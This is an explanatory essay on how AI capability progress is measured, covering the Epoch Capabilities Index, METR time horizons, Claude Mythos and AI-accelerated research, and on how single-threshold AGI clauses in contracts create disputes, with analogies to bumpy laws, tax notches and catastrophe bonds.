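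The benchmarks also change over time, as researchers tend to write new tests for whatever current models are starting to do well. If many new tests require long chains of reasoning just as companies release models trained to reason, the ECI can rise faster partly because the questions have changed. This might explain some of the acceleration that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. Even if the ECI perfectly measured how well models answer test questions, capability in the wider world might not rise at the same rate.

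This argument is persuasive against claims that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress has sped up by exactly half, but it is much weaker against rankings. The index also predicts other measures with some success. Ho and colleagues modeled the relationship between index scores and time horizons using about 60 percent of the models in METR's data, then tested it on the rest. The scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. However, both measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, so they may share the same distortions.

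The lack of a natural unit matters less for a commitment with a single threshold than for a graduated one. With a threshold, the parties only have to agree on whether a model is above or below it. But if a company had to spend an extra $10 million on safety for every ECI point, a point would have to mean the same thing all the way up the scale. A graduated commitment can avoid this problem by using a quantity with a real unit, such as dollars.

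Even a threshold would need careful drafting. A model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models, and Epoch AI may change the two fixed points in future. As with ARC-AGI-3, the parties would have to name a version. They would also have to decide how to handle uncertainty. If a contract set the threshold at 170 and a model's likely range was 167 to 173, the parties could reasonably disagree about whether the model had reached it.

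A contract that depended on detecting an acceleration would be even riskier. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. They sensibly recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, but it would be a poor trigger for billions of dollars in payments.

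### Progress that arrives in releases

Companies release models on particular days, so even steady progress reaches the public in steps. Suppose a company's best internal model gains one ECI point a month, and the company releases its latest version in January, July, August and the following February. The public sees gains of 6 points, 1 point and 6 points. A contract that defined a jump as a gain of at least 5 points between releases would count two jumps, even though the company's internal progress was steady. It would count none if the company released a model every month.

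Frequent releases can have the opposite effect and make progress look faster than it is. To guard against this, Epoch AI also ran its analysis on daily values, drawing a straight line from each record-setting model to the next. This corrects for the number of releases, but it doesn't account for what a company had built and not released.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open mathematical problems. It had not yet published the results when Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) described the announcement in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. A count of published proofs would show none of this progress until OpenAI released the results, and then show it all at once.

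Outsiders can also be slow to discover what released models can do. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a research area and told them to make progress, and within weeks the agents had produced more apparent results than the two researchers could check. Some of these results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months. The model had this ability before the experiment, but the researchers hadn't tried it, so an observer might wrongly date the ability to the experiment.

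This gives a developer some control over when a trigger appears to be met. If a commitment depends on released models, the developer can delay the trigger by delaying a release. If it depends on internal models, outsiders need regular access to test results to tell whether the trigger has been met. Regular internal testing would at least show the parties whether a big step between releases had built up gradually.

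### When an index hides the ability that matters

Suppose an index is the plain average of 41 benchmarks, one of which tests whether an AI can break into computers. In a normal year, every score rises by 5 points. One year, the hacking score rises by 80 points and the other 40 scores rise by 5. The average then rises by about 7 points, which looks like a slightly better year than normal. If a commitment required new security measures only when the average reached a certain level, those measures could still be years away even though AI could already hack well enough to be dangerous.

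The ECI is more sophisticated than an average but shares its weakness of reducing many abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. They found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one involving images, than their overall scores predicted. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. The index may also leave out an ability altogether. Epoch AI's separate index for cybersecurity uses many benchmarks that the general ECI doesn't include.

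Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a partial remedy by re-estimating a model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field. A model might score 155 overall but 160 in mathematics. Even a single field can be too broad for a commitment about one danger. An AI could improve gradually at most cybersecurity tasks but suddenly become able to carry out a complete attack, because every step of the attack has to work.

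If a trigger is about hacking, the parties should test hacking directly and record how far the AI gets as well as whether it succeeds. In the 20-step example, partial scores would have given plenty of warning, because the AI was already getting 16 steps right while it still almost never finished the task. They would give much less warning of abilities like those Baherwani and colleagues studied, where the probability of the right answer barely changed until the model had nearly learned the task.

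## What the record shows about steady trends and jumps

On broad measures, AI capability has risen fairly steadily since 2023, but the trend has steepened at least once and probably twice. Jumps are easier to find in single fields and tasks, and some of them are partly due to how people measure capability.

### What researchers expected

Long before there was much data, AI researchers argued about how abruptly advanced AI would arrive, in what they call the takeoff debate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with nearly as large an effect, because many companies will compete to profit from each improvement. His "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period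 before it first doubled in a single year, whereas at 3 percent growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a sharper break. One of his main examples is human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar structure, but only humans have walked on the Moon. If a modest change to a mind can matter that much, a company might find an improvement that takes its AI from fairly useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so a large gain in that ability was still available. AI companies constantly search for such gains and should find the smaller ones first.

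AI Impacts, a research group, looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. It found ten jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, for the power of explosives, and the steamship Great Eastern, for the size of ships. Jumps this large are rare, and probably rarer than the survey suggests, because AI Impacts deliberately looked at many cases where people already suspected a jump.

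Forecasters still disagree about how fast AI capabilities will improve. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this as one of three main points of disagreement. They observe that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### General capability since 2023

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives the longest broad record. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 20-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 took less than 14 months, when it would have taken two and a half years at the earlier rate.

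Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, which weakens the first half of this comparison. A newer analysis by Epoch AI avoids this problem by grouping models by type instead of date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Other models improved by 6 points a year.

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested more carefully whether the pace had changed. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Because anyone can make a flexible curve fit past data, the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each one to the scores up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

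Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so there was a one-off jump as well as a faster trend.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in their recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

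There is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the scores about as well as the two lines did. The curves and the lines lead to very different forecasts, because progress along a straight line continues at the same pace, while progress along an accelerating curve keeps getting faster. The cause of the change is also unclear, because within a few months companies had started to use more computing power to answer each question, to train models more heavily by trial and reward, and to have them reason in writing.

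The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that sped up consist mostly of maths and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

METR's time horizon, measured here at a 50 percent success rate, shows the faster pace most clearly. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the figures for several leading models, and readers can calculate from them how quickly the horizon doubled.

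| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. The estimates for recent models are too rough to be sure that this was a jump, though it looks like one. Even after METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

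### Gains across ordinary work

Most jobs aren't made up of maths and programming. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, therefore draws its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which AI could save at least 10 percent of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to turn them into short, realistic assignments. They collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience of the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that an AI had written them. A rating of 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

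The researchers asked whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave or a rising tide. The answer depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Progress resembles a wave if the fall is steep. Suppose AI nearly always succeeds at one-hour tasks and nearly always fails at ten-hour tasks. A modest improvement then lets it succeed at a whole group of tasks at once, and people who do those tasks see it go from useless to dependable in a short time. Progress resembles a tide if success falls only slightly with length, because each improvement then raises the success rate a little on almost every task.

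Mertens and colleagues found broad, gradual improvement in AI capability. When a task took people ten times as long, an AI's success rate fell from 60 percent to about 53 percent. When they applied the same formula to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, which would take the rate from 60 percent to about 34 percent. Newer models had almost the same slope as older ones but did better at tasks of every length. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

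In the MIT data, the length of task that AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. At that pace, the length grows about 22-fold in a year, but because the MIT curve is so flat, the success rate on any one task rises by only about 9 percentage points. On METR's steeper curve, the same growth in length would raise the success rate from 60 percent to about 86 percent. A doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming useful unless the slope is also known, and the MIT team prefers to measure progress by success rates.

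Mertens and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why the slopes differ so much. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks, some of which take only seconds, barely changed its slope. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's problems mostly have definite right answers, and one bug can ruin a program, while a lesson plan with a weak paragraph can still be acceptable.

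The design of the MIT study probably also flattened its curve. Each assignment had to be self-contained and fit into about 150 words, and the models had to answer in no more than 700. The study therefore left out finding information, dealing with other people and keeping many files consistent, which account for much of the difficulty of a week-long job. Each assignment also went to only five models, so the researchers could measure how success rates changed across thousands of tasks but couldn't follow a single task through many generations of AI.

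The study is still the best evidence that AI has improved gradually across a wide range of written work, but its newest model dates from August 2025, even though workers rated answers until July 2026. The researchers project that by 2030 AI will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. If progress has sped up since their data ended, success rates could exceed this range.

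### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after it released Opus 4.6. The new model was strikingly good at breaking into computers, and Anthropic did not make it generally available. Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On that index Mythos was about six months of progress in two, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

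Mythos broke a trend, on Anthropic's measure and among Anthropic's models. The size of the break depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated that its models' pace of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 if the change began with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, though the higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos.

Epoch AI hadn't published a score for Mythos when Todd wrote, but outsiders estimated it at about 161 on the ECI, close to the trend for the whole industry. A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that this estimate was just Anthropic's own data converted to Epoch AI's scale. The two verdicts differ mainly because one compares Mythos with earlier Anthropic models and the other with models from the whole industry, rather than because they use different indices.

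In March 2026, OpenAI's best model had an Epoch AI score of 159 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 155, so Anthropic had to gain about four points just to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 a little over two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the outside estimate of Mythos's score is about right, the model was a jump for Anthropic but hardly one for the industry.

Todd also suggests Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward this way, but it can't make its models five times larger every two months. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos, was back on the old trend line. This fits the explanation that much of Mythos's lead came from its size.

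AI-assisted research is a less likely cause. In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive. They estimated on average that Mythos made them four times as productive, but Mythos couldn't have helped much to build itself, and an outside researcher estimated its true gain at only 1.6 times. Todd calculates that even this gain would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also requires computing power. Anthropic credited its human researchers but said it couldn't publish the details. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, catching up or a large training run, which was reasonable given the evidence available that spring.

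### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a jump in a whole field. Proofs of other famous conjectures followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement during the autumn of 2026. AI had solved very few important open problems before 2026, so a chart of such solutions stays near zero for decades and then rises sharply.

This is all-or-nothing scoring again, so the chart exaggerates how suddenly AI improved. Suppose a company tries each new model on 1,000 open problems, and the chance of solving each one rises tenfold per generation, from 0.01 percent to 0.1, 1 and then 10 percent. The company should expect 0.1 solutions from the first model, then 1, 10 and 100. Despite this steady improvement, the public will probably hear nothing about the first model and a great deal about the fourth.

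The number of proofs also depends on how many problems a company tries, how much computing power it uses on each one, and when it publishes.

A better test is whether mathematical ability rose above its earlier trend. Epoch AI's maths index had already begun rising faster when reasoning models arrived, so AI was improving quickly at mathematics well before the autumn. But that analysis dates from April 2026, and the index has little room left to show later gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on its hardest component, the top tier of FrontierMath, so a model that can solve famous open problems can't score much higher there than one that can't.

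In 2021 Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, so the result is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's general view, but AI clearly progressed faster in mathematics than Christiano expected.

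AI most likely improved at mathematics quickly but continuously until it could solve open problems in large numbers. That was still a real jump for mathematicians, who care whether a theorem has been proved, not how close the previous model came.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence that the general trend has become steeper again is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving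 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In April, Anthropic had calculated almost the same acceleration for a trend starting with Opus 4.5, but from very few models. Mythos now looks more like an early point on a steeper trend than a fluke, although METR's estimate presumably includes Mythos and so isn't independent evidence.

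Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The published ECI records give a similar figure for the industry. The best score rose from 150 in October 2025 to 174 in November 2026, or about 22 points a year, roughly one and a half times the earlier pace of 14.

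METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

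If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. A model's capability depends on how much computing power a company uses to train it and on how good the company's methods are. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But better methods require both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

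pace of improvement in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, a company needs four times the labour to double this pace and nine times to triple it. Methods also become harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, therefore guesses that AI is now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times, though people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

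Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would have a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, in which labour counts slightly more than compute and a fourfold gain in labour makes methods improve about 2.1 times as fast. If experiment compute has also doubled, labour only has to rise by a factor of 2.3 to produce the same result. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

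The objection is good, but the two causes are hard to separate. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had given it more ideas to test, then AI partly caused the increase in compute too. The dispute matters mostly for what happens next, because a company can't keep increasing its research compute faster than it can buy chips, but better AI could keep speeding up the work that produces the next AI.

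This feedback could make a smooth curve very steep. Suppose the first new generation of AI takes ten months to build, and each generation lets researchers work 25 percent faster. The next three take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 months. The tenth takes about six weeks and arrives less than four years after the work began. Each generation is an improvement of the same size and takes 20 percent less time than the one before, so nobody could point to a moment when progress jumped. But someone who extended the original ten-month pace would expect only four generations in that time.

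The example assumes that every generation requires the same amount of research. If each one requires 25 percent more than the last, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes ten months. Progress therefore speeds up only if AI becomes more helpful faster than the remaining problems become harder. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But one year of data from one company can't show that the pace will keep rising.

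Even a smooth trend can surprise specialists. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads METR's report as implying that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive of their forecasts from less than three months earlier had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. They may be putting too much weight on one heavily redacted report, but the size of their revision shows that a trend can steepen with little warning.

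### An index, a domain and a task

We can compare the candidate jumps using AI Impacts' method, which measures how far ahead of the earlier trend each model was. The ECI scores in this table come from Epoch AI, and the predictions continue the slope before each model, so all the figures are approximate.

| Model | Index | Score predicted by earlier trend | Actual score | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
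| o1-mini, September 2024 | ECI | 131.4 | 136.6 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's version | 156 | 161 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ECI | 165 | 169 | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | ECI | 168 | 174 | 5 months |

The largest break came with reasoning models. By December 2024, OpenAI's o1 had extended the lead over the old trend to about a year and a half. That is far shorter than the century-long jumps in AI Impacts' survey, although AI advances much more in a year than shipbuilding does. The leads in 2026 are smaller, and Epoch AI's scores for leading models are typically uncertain by about three points either way, so Astra's lead could be mostly noise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*.

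General indices sometimes rank models differently. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but Astra ranked below it on Artificial Analysis's index. At the level of a whole index, the evidence supports steady growth with occasional changes of pace. It does not show any single release since 2023 that moved AI from far below human ability to far above it.

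Progress in single domains is less regular. Progress in maths and programming sped up sharply when reasoning models arrived, because companies could train on problems with checkable answers. In the MIT data, success rates rose by similar amounts with newer models in most groups of occupations, but from different starting levels. Across all the models, success rates ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in the written parts of installation and repair. One field can therefore move years ahead of another while the general index stays close to its trend.

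The clearest jumps are on single tasks and benchmarks. Within two months, the score on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while the ECI rose by only 8 points.

Even then, AI usually starts to succeed at a kind of task long before it becomes reliable at it. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50 percent success rate, slightly longer than the figure in Understanding AI, but only one hour at 80 percent. If both horizons double every three months, AI will take nearly a year to go from completing half of 14-hour tasks to completing 80 percent. These are averages, and a particular task can go from failure to success in one release. But if a contract refers to AI that "can do" two days' work, the parties could disagree for most of a year about whether that means half the time or four times out of five.

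## How a single threshold affects the people it binds

When AI improves gradually but a contract's terms change all at once, a tiny difference in capability can determine who receives billions of dollars. Lawyers and economists have studied the same mismatch in criminal sentences and taxes, and their work helps predict how the parties to an AGI clause will behave.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

A law is bumpy if a gradual change in someone's conduct sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes a dramatic one. The legal scholar Adam Kolber set out this idea in a 2014 article, "Smooth and Bumpy Laws", and explains it with light switches in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). A dimmer is smooth because each small turn of the knob gives a little more light. An ordinary switch is bumpy because it does nothing for the first part of its travel and then turns the light fully on. An Arkansas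 sentencing rule works like the ordinary switch. Selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, so dealers 100 feet and 900 feet away face the same extra penalty, and a dealer 1,001 feet away faces none.

Kolber says that bumpy laws create "rounding error", because a court has to round the outcome someone deserves to the nearest one available. A contract can create the same error. Suppose an investor's fair share of revenue falls gradually from 20 percent to nothing as AI improves, but the contract makes the whole change at the halfway point. The investor receives 20 percent just before that point and nothing just after it, when 10 percent would be fair in both cases.

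Bumpiness also makes mistakes more serious. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, points out that putting the line slightly in the wrong place produces a slightly wrong result under a smooth law but can produce a hugely wrong one under a bumpy law. Still, a sudden consequence isn't necessarily a drafting mistake. Kolber accepts that some bumps are worth having because they make law cheaper to apply and easier to know in advance, and Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, identifies practical and doctrinal obstacles to smoothing the law.

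### Rules and standards

How suddenly the consequence arrives is separate from how easily people can locate the line. Lawyers address the second question by distinguishing rules from standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A ban on driving above 60 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unsafe speed is a standard. Kolber points out that either kind can be smooth or bumpy, and speeding fines show all four combinations.

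| | Bumpy | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 for driving above 60 mph | $10 for each mph above 60 |
| Standard | $100 for driving at an unsafe speed | A fine that rises with the danger |

OpenAI's 2019 licence to Microsoft set a threshold that takes judgment to apply, and a great deal changes at once when it is crossed. This combination is the hardest to plan around, because the parties must prepare for a large change without knowing where the threshold is.

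There was still a reasonable case for drafting the clause as a standard, with its meaning to be settled after the event. Someone has to decide what a legal term means, either in advance or later. Deciding in advance makes sense for a speed limit, which the police will apply millions of times. An AGI clause applies once at most, and in 2019 nobody knew which tests of AI would still be meaningful when the time came. The drawback of deciding later is that the parties have to act before they know what the term means. An investor considering whether to build a data centre for OpenAI's models would want to know how long its licence will last, and a standard leaves that uncertain.

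Even a neutral expert would struggle to apply such a standard without knowing its purpose. Kolber imagines a hundred women lined up by height and asks where in the line the "tall" ones begin. The question has no sensible answer unless we know whether they need to reach a high shelf or play professional basketball. A panel deciding whether an AI is AGI faces the same problem. It should look for dangerous abilities if the clause exists to keep dangerous technology out of commerce, but those abilities hardly matter if the clause exists to release a company from its investor once the investor has had a good return. Kolber thinks jurors would draw better lines if courts told them what sentences depend on their verdict, and a panel on AGI would probably benefit from similar information.

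### Bunching below a notch

Tax economists have measured how people respond when taxes change abruptly at an income threshold. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, distinguish a kink, where the tax rate on extra income steps up, from a notch, where the total tax bill jumps. An ordinary bracketed income tax has kinks, so earning one more dollar never reduces anyone's after-tax income.

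At a tax notch, earning more can leave a person with less. Suppose a country taxes a person's whole income at 5 percent if they earn up to $100,000, and at 7.5 percent if they earn more. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $95,000, but someone who earns $101,000 keeps only $93,425. People have to earn about $102,700 to be as well off as they were at $100,000, so anyone who understood the tax would have no financial reason to choose an income in between.

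Pakistan's income tax had notches, cutoffs at which the total tax owed jumped. Kleven and Waseem studied the country's tax records in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012) and found that taxpayers bunched on the low-tax side of the cutoffs, with gaps in the distribution on the high-tax side. The version published in 2013, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, describes the bunching as large and sharp. But most people whose incomes fell in the range where earning less would have left them better off did not respond. Kleven and Waseem infer that without the frictions that kept these people from responding, the bunching would have been extremely large, even though people's underlying sensitivity to tax rates is modest.

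A taxpayer may not know the rules or may be unable to change their hours. A company with billions of dollars at stake has lawyers who know exactly where the threshold is, so it should respond more strongly than most taxpayers did. If it would lose by crossing a capability threshold, it can delay a release, stop training a little early, or leave out a skill that the test measures. To outsiders, AI progress would seem to stall just below the threshold. A company that would gain by crossing can instead train its model specifically on what the test measures. In both cases the threshold distorts the evidence that the decider needs.

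### How long the parties can disagree

A simple model shows what determines the length of the disputed period:

disputed period = (spread between the parties' readings + measurement uncertainty) / speed of growth

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a developer and an investor measure AI on the same index, but the developer thinks a score of 160 counts as AGI and the investor thinks it takes 180. Any measured score could be wrong by 5 points in either direction. The developer can start to claim AGI when the true score is 155, because a test might show 160. The investor can keep denying it until the true score is 185, because a test might still show less than 180. AI therefore has to gain 30 points before the dispute ends, which takes two years at 15 points a year. If the developer pays the investor $6 billion a year until AGI arrives, $12 billion depends on which of them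 is right.

| | Disputed period | Amount at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 years | $12 billion |
| Spread of 10 points instead of 20 | 16 months | $8 billion |
| No measurement uncertainty | 16 months | $8 billion |
| Growth of 5 points a year | 6 years | $36 billion |
| Growth of 30 points a year | 1 year | $6 billion |

A perfect test would remove only a third of the dispute, because the parties would still disagree about what score counts as AGI. Slow progress is usually easier to adapt to, but it makes this dispute worse because AI spends longer in the range of scores that only some parties count as AGI.

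If one release raised the score by 40 points, from 150 to 190, it would cross the whole band and leave almost nothing to argue about. But the same jump from 130 to 170 would land in the middle of the band and leave another year of dispute. The parties shouldn't count on a jump this large, since even the first reasoning model was only about five points above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

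The model rests on the optimistic assumption that both parties accept the same index. When capability is uneven, they may not, and their readings could then differ by many years of progress. As more money depends on the answer, each party also gains more by adopting an extreme reading, which can widen the gap and lengthen the dispute.

### What each side stands to gain

In the example, the developer gains by declaring AGI early and the investor gains by denying it. Neither has to lie, because people can reasonably disagree by 30 points, and each side can find an expert who sincerely supports its position.

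Both sides can also gain by changing the test. At $6 billion a year and 15 points a year, each point is worth $400 million. If the developer persuades the decider to use a newer version of the index on which its models score 5 points higher, it saves $2 billion. The investor would save the same amount if the decider added a few tasks that AI does poorly and the score fell by 5 points. Either side could therefore gain far more from a seemingly technical argument about benchmarks than it would pay the experts who make it.

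The parties may prefer to renegotiate. Suppose the decider will give the developer either the full $12 billion or nothing. The developer thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, so it expects to gain $7.2 billion. The investor puts the developer's chance at 40 percent, so it expects to lose $4.8 billion. If a fight would cost each of them $500 million, the developer won't settle for less than $6.7 billion and the investor won't pay more than $5.3 billion, so they fight. If it would cost each of them $1.5 billion, the developer will accept as little as $5.7 billion and the investor will pay up to $6.3 billion, so they have room for a deal.

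A fight over the clause tends to do more damage as the disputed period approaches. Ten years before AGI, uncertainty about the clause hardly affects anyone's plans. Once AGI seems close, a developer that wants to sell shares or sign a new partner has to explain that it might soon owe billions of dollars more or less than its accounts suggest. The best time for a deal is therefore when the trigger is near but still in doubt. Once AI meets even the investor's definition of AGI, the developer has won the argument and has no reason to pay for a settlement. Microsoft and OpenAI's renegotiations in 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern, although OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure.

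### Catastrophe bonds

Other industries have used contracts that depend on a single event for decades. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft to catastrophe bonds. An insurer that uses one pays investors interest, and keeps some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The column is right that these bonds led to disputes, which it describes as bitter. But it also says the market has since moved towards triggers that are easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place, when the market has actually moved away from them. This trend is therefore not an encouraging precedent for people who want to replace "AGI" with something measurable.

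The best-known dispute involved Nelson Re, a 2008 bond that covered a reinsurer called Glacier Re. It had an indemnity trigger, so the payout depended on Glacier Re's own losses. Artemis' *Nelson Re cat bond saga comes to a close as notes mature* (2013) gives the history. In July 2011 Glacier Re submitted a claim for nearly $27 million. The accountants checking it couldn't calculate the loss because the two sides disagreed about whether the bond covered certain older policies. Glacier Re went to arbitration in January 2012 and gave up about a year later. Investors were due to get all their money back in March 2013, but repeated extensions had kept it locked up during the dispute.

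The obvious alternative is a parametric trigger, which depends on a physical measurement. According to Artemis' *Is ‘basis risk’ the right question when considering parametric triggers?* (2015), almost 45 percent of new catastrophe bonds by value had parametric triggers in 2001 to 2003, but only 0.7 percent did in 2014. The share recovered somewhat in 2015, but Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) reports just over 3 percent for the second quarter of 2026. The share with indemnity triggers rose from 67.5 percent in 2022 to almost 78 percent in 2026, the highest on record, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026).

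Insurers mostly prefer indemnity triggers because a physical measurement can miss the harm. Jamaica had a $150 million parametric bond when Hurricane Beryl struck in 2024. The storm did significant damage, but the bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure didn't meet the threshold. When the much stronger Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the same bond paid in full by December. The actuary Xuan You (2026), in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, uses the two storms to illustrate basis risk, the risk that a payout won't match the loss. This risk also led some investors to decline a parametric bond from the American railway company Amtrak, because a storm might trigger it without causing a major loss to insurers.

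Outside measurement doesn't always prevent a lawsuit either. Payment on a bond called Mariah Re depended on a bulletin from one data company and a report from another. After the insurer received all $100 million of the investors' money, Mariah Re sued the insurer and both companies, according to JD Supra.

A benchmark score would be the AGI equivalent of air pressure. The parties could read it quickly, but a model might reach the required score without being able to do the work the investor cared about, or do the work without reaching the score. Insurers can often choose the more accurate trigger because accountants know how to add up losses, even if it takes a long time, but nobody has a comparable method for adding up general intelligence. Insurers can also reduce the cost of a near miss by making a catastrophe bond's payout proportional to the measured quantity, as the OECD notes, so that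 a small measurement error changes the payment only slightly.

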